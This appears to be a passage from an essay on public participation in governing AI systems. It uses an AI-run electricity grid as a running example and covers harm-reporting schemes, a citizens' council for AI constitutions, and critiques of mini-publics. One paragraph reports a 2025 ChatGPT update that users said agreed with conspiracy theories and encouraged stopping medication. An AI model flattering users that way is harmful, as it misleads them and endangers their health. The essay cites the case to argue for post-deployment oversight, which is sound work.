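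The public would still be involved after a yes at that point, because developers still have to decide what data to collect, what the system should aim for and how to trade accuracy against fairness or cost. Few residents could choose between types of neural network, but residents could say how much they care about getting an explanation, and whether they can get one depends partly on the type chosen. Bachmann and colleagues also think that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight at some stages, and that a deliberative council with expert advice could set the weights.

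Their framework helps locate these decisions and compare ways of making them, but it doesn't supply a procedure. The city would still have to say who votes on each use and how large a change counts as a new use. If the forecasting software starts recommending cuts that engineers nearly always approve, it has probably acquired a new use that nobody decided on.

Some problems appear only after a system is in service. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained online that it was agreeing with conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that the complaints worked because the fault was widespread and made for entertaining posts. Complaints about a duller fault that harmed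 a few hundred people might never have spread.

Dai and colleagues propose that the people a system affects should be able to report bad experiences to a body that pools the reports, looks for patterns and acts when it finds one. The United States already does this for vaccines. If a side effect turns up more often than expected, as heart inflammation did after some COVID-19 vaccinations, health authorities investigate and warn people. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

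Suppose an average of two households in the district report a failure of medical equipment on an ordinary hot afternoon, but nine do during the first cut. If the reports are independent, chance alone would produce nine or more about once in 4,200 afternoons. The city could agree in advance to suspend the cuts after such a result until someone has investigated. A single report wouldn't show that the cuts caused the failure, and an ordinary opinion poll might not include any of the nine households.

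It matters who receives the reports, because if the grid system collected complaints about itself, it could define the baseline so that nothing ever looked unusual. Dai and colleagues allow for schemes run by the developer, by a customer such as a hospital, or by an outside body. Reports reach even an independent scheme only after someone has been harmed, so such schemes suit mistakes that people can survive and put right.

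### A citizens' council for AI constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes giving citizens a lasting say over the documents that shape AI models' behaviour, such as Anthropic's constitution. A council of 100 people, chosen at random from across the United States, would serve for two years. After a three-month briefing, they would select three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public. A public submission would need 100,000 signatures.

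A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models to follow one of the three constitutions, but one willing to give up the contracts could use a different constitution. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would check the submissions, test how models behaved under each selected constitution, and call the council back if new capabilities made one of them inadequate. Later councils could keep, amend or replace the constitutions.

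This gives the council more power than participants in the companies' consultations had. The source of that power is also easy to understand, because a government may decide what it buys. The randomly chosen citizens would need a law or procurement rule that tied federal contracts to their decision, but they wouldn't need authority over every AI company.

Frazier expects the influence to spread, since large firms may prefer models that meet the government's standard. The further it spreads, the less the government's role as a customer can justify it. People in other countries would use the same models but could not sit on the council. Even within the United States, a random draw of 100 people would have a 37 per cent chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, unless the organisers reserved places.

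Government and industry experts would also write the training materials. That is hard to avoid, since somebody has to explain how AI works, but a company whose constitution is one of the options would have an obvious interest in how it is explained. It would help to have a varied group of outsiders vet the materials, as Stanford does with its briefing materials.

### People who did not deliberate

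In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that a mini-public can't make binding decisions for everyone else. The better the deliberation works, the more its members change their minds, and the less their views resemble those of people who didn't take part. Citizens told to accept the mini-public's conclusion would have to defer to people they never chose and whose reasoning they didn't follow.

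In 2004, an assembly of about 160 randomly selected British Columbia residents spent most of a year studying voting systems, then voted 146 to 7, or about 95 per cent, for a new one. Support was much lower when the province put the proposal to a referendum in 2005. It won 57.7 per cent of the vote, just under the 60 per cent the government required. If the assembly's vote had been binding, the 42 per cent who voted against the proposal would have had good reason to ask who had chosen the assembly to decide.

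In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll represents what the whole public would think under good conditions, and that people who didn't take part still belonged to the population the organisers sampled. This is a good reason for a council to take the results seriously, but as a claim to authority it has the weakness of all hypothetical consent, since the other residents haven't had the discussion or accepted the cuts.

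Lafont would keep mini-publics and use them to challenge majority opinion, to warn the public that a policy differs from what informed citizens would support, and to prepare debate on issues that few people have noticed yet. A panel on the grid could do all of this and publish its reasons, and the council or the voters would then decide.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a more general doubt about mini-publics, which is that they appeal to people who want democracy without the struggle for power. Someone still chooses the topic, writes the briefing and invites the experts. If the grid's operator did these things, participants might have two weeks of excellent discussion and never consider whether the city should have bought more generating capacity.

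A jury applies law that others have made, to one case, and a court can hear an appeal. The fact that jurors bind people who weren't in the courtroom therefore counts less against Lafont than it may seem to. A panel that divided up an agreed number of hours of power cuts would be somewhat like a jury, but one that decided whether an AI system should control the grid at all would be much more like a legislature.

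### Cost, delay and emergencies

Deliberation takes time and money, as the consultation for the sedative trial did. If the grid system had to consult that carefully before each cut, it would not finish consulting until after the heatwave had ended.

A city doesn't have to deliberate before every cut. It can deliberate once, in winter, about a policy that covers every hot afternoon of the following summer. If the process takes 600 hours of staff time and the policy governs 30 cuts, that is 20 hours per cut. The policy would need clear limits, or the system could apply it to an event that nobody had discussed.

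Delay can also harm people, for example if they fall ill in blackouts before a panel has started its work. In that case, the council might authorise a cautious temporary plan that expires in September and hold the fuller debate before renewing it. This approach works for cuts the city can stop, but it is poorly suited to actions that can't be reversed.

Emergencies call for the same separation between making the rule and applying it. Britain's code for severe electricity shortages divides customers into blocks that lose power in turn, for three hours at a time. Certain essential sites can apply for protection. Nobody would poll customers on the day, but they can look up their block beforehand and know that the other blocks will lose power too.

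Even when an event that nobody planned for leaves only minutes to act, the operator should afterward tell the people affected what happened, as researchers should after an emergency trial without consent. It should also let someone independent check whether there was really no alternative.

### Whether the public can judge new technology

Some people think the public should not be asked about AI at all. In November 2026, after an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive why nobody had voted on AI, an opinion piece in Townhall argued that nobody should. It claimed that fear usually wins, so a society that voted on every advance would stop advancing, and it cited the remark often attributed to Henry Ford that customers would have asked for faster horses. It also argued that a vote can provide legitimacy without competence, and that developers already answer to customers and government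 regulation.

The evidence on fear is less discouraging than this suggests. In ten national samples between 2023 and 2025, the Stanford lab asked people before and after deliberation whether AI had a positive effect on their lives. The share who said yes rose in all ten, by amounts ranging from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. In the United States it rose from 38 to 47 per cent in 2025. The samples included the nearly 900 people from five countries in Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Meta helped to organise these forums, so a sceptic may suspect that the briefing was biased, but the participants showed no sign of panic.

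The sceptics have a better case on technical competence. After an event about AI, seven in eight participants still couldn't say what kind of data language models use. A city shouldn't ask such a group which cable will overheat. But it can ask whether an hour without power is worse at noon or at six, or whether the same street should lose power first twice, because engineering knowledge can't answer those questions for the residents.

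The market is also a weak check on the grid because residents can't leave it, and *Townhall* does leave a role for democracy in deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches. Whether an AI system may disconnect people's homes is such a decision.

### The grid system's actions, from thermostats to lives

The table shows what these arguments support for six actions the grid system might take. An asterisk marks an entry that people who accept most of the arguments could still dispute.

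| Action | Participation | Prior authority | Minority protection | Means of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the temperature in public libraries by one degree for an afternoon | A brief poll of library users* | The council lets the system choose within a set range | Cooler rooms for people with a medical need | Staff can reset the thermostat at once |
| Turn down air conditioners in private homes for two hours | Each household decides whether to join | An agreement with each household | No penalty for declining | The household can override the system, even in a shortage* |
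| Cut power for an hour at a time, in rotation around the city | Public consultation and a deliberative poll* | A council resolution within its legal powers | Equal turns, with exemptions for medical equipment | Operators can restore power, and the resolution expires after the summer |
| Cut power repeatedly to one district | Deliberation in the city, and separately in the district | A resolution that names the district and limits the hours | Compensation, a right of appeal and a district veto* | The district can withdraw before summer, and a set pattern of harm reports suspends the cuts |
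| Make a planned cut that endangers lives | Public debate, and direct talks with each household at risk | A specific legal power, and a human decision on each cut* | Working backup power before the cut, whatever the majority wants* | None for a death, so independent checks must come first |
| Make an emergency cut with minutes to act | None at the time, but public debate on the rules beforehand | A standing emergency power | Protection for hospitals and known medical users | Power returns when the danger ends, and an independent review follows |

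The library is the one case where a brief poll may be enough. The council has already delegated the choice, and a mistake would leave a few people too warm for an afternoon, which a librarian can correct by turning a dial. Someone who cares about control of the agenda, as Christiano does, might still want users to be able to suggest other ways of saving power, but a suggestion box would probably be enough for that.

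The override for private homes is disputed because a scheme that everyone can leave during a shortage may fail when the city most needs it. Households could knowingly give up the override in return for a larger payment. The Colorado case suggests that the company should then remind them more than once that they have given it up.

For rotating power cuts, a properly debated council vote may be enough without a deliberative poll, because councillors already have the authority and everyone bears the burden in turn. A deliberative poll could still reveal where cuts of equal length impose unequal burdens. For example, an hour without power at noon is harder on a restaurant than on an empty flat.

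A district veto is harder to settle, because every district might want to use one. But this district is refusing only to bear all the cuts itself. As long as rotating cuts among the districts would also prevent the blackout, the council has little reason to override the refusal. If only this district's cable could relieve the overload, the council would have a stronger case for overriding it, and would owe the district much more in compensation.

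Requiring a human decision on each dangerous cut makes someone answerable for it. The requirement adds little if that person has to approve 40 cuts in a morning and has no time to look into any of them. Some engineers might prefer a well-tested automatic rule that can't disconnect a registered ventilator.

People also disagree about whether the city must provide backup power before it makes any dangerous power cut. Someone who wants to minimise deaths could defend endangering one person to prevent a blackout that would endanger 20. Others would say the city may not deliberately cut off a person's life support to spare other people, at least while a battery could keep it running. Both sides could agree that the votes of the 20 people who would be safer don't settle the matter, and that the city should buy the battery.
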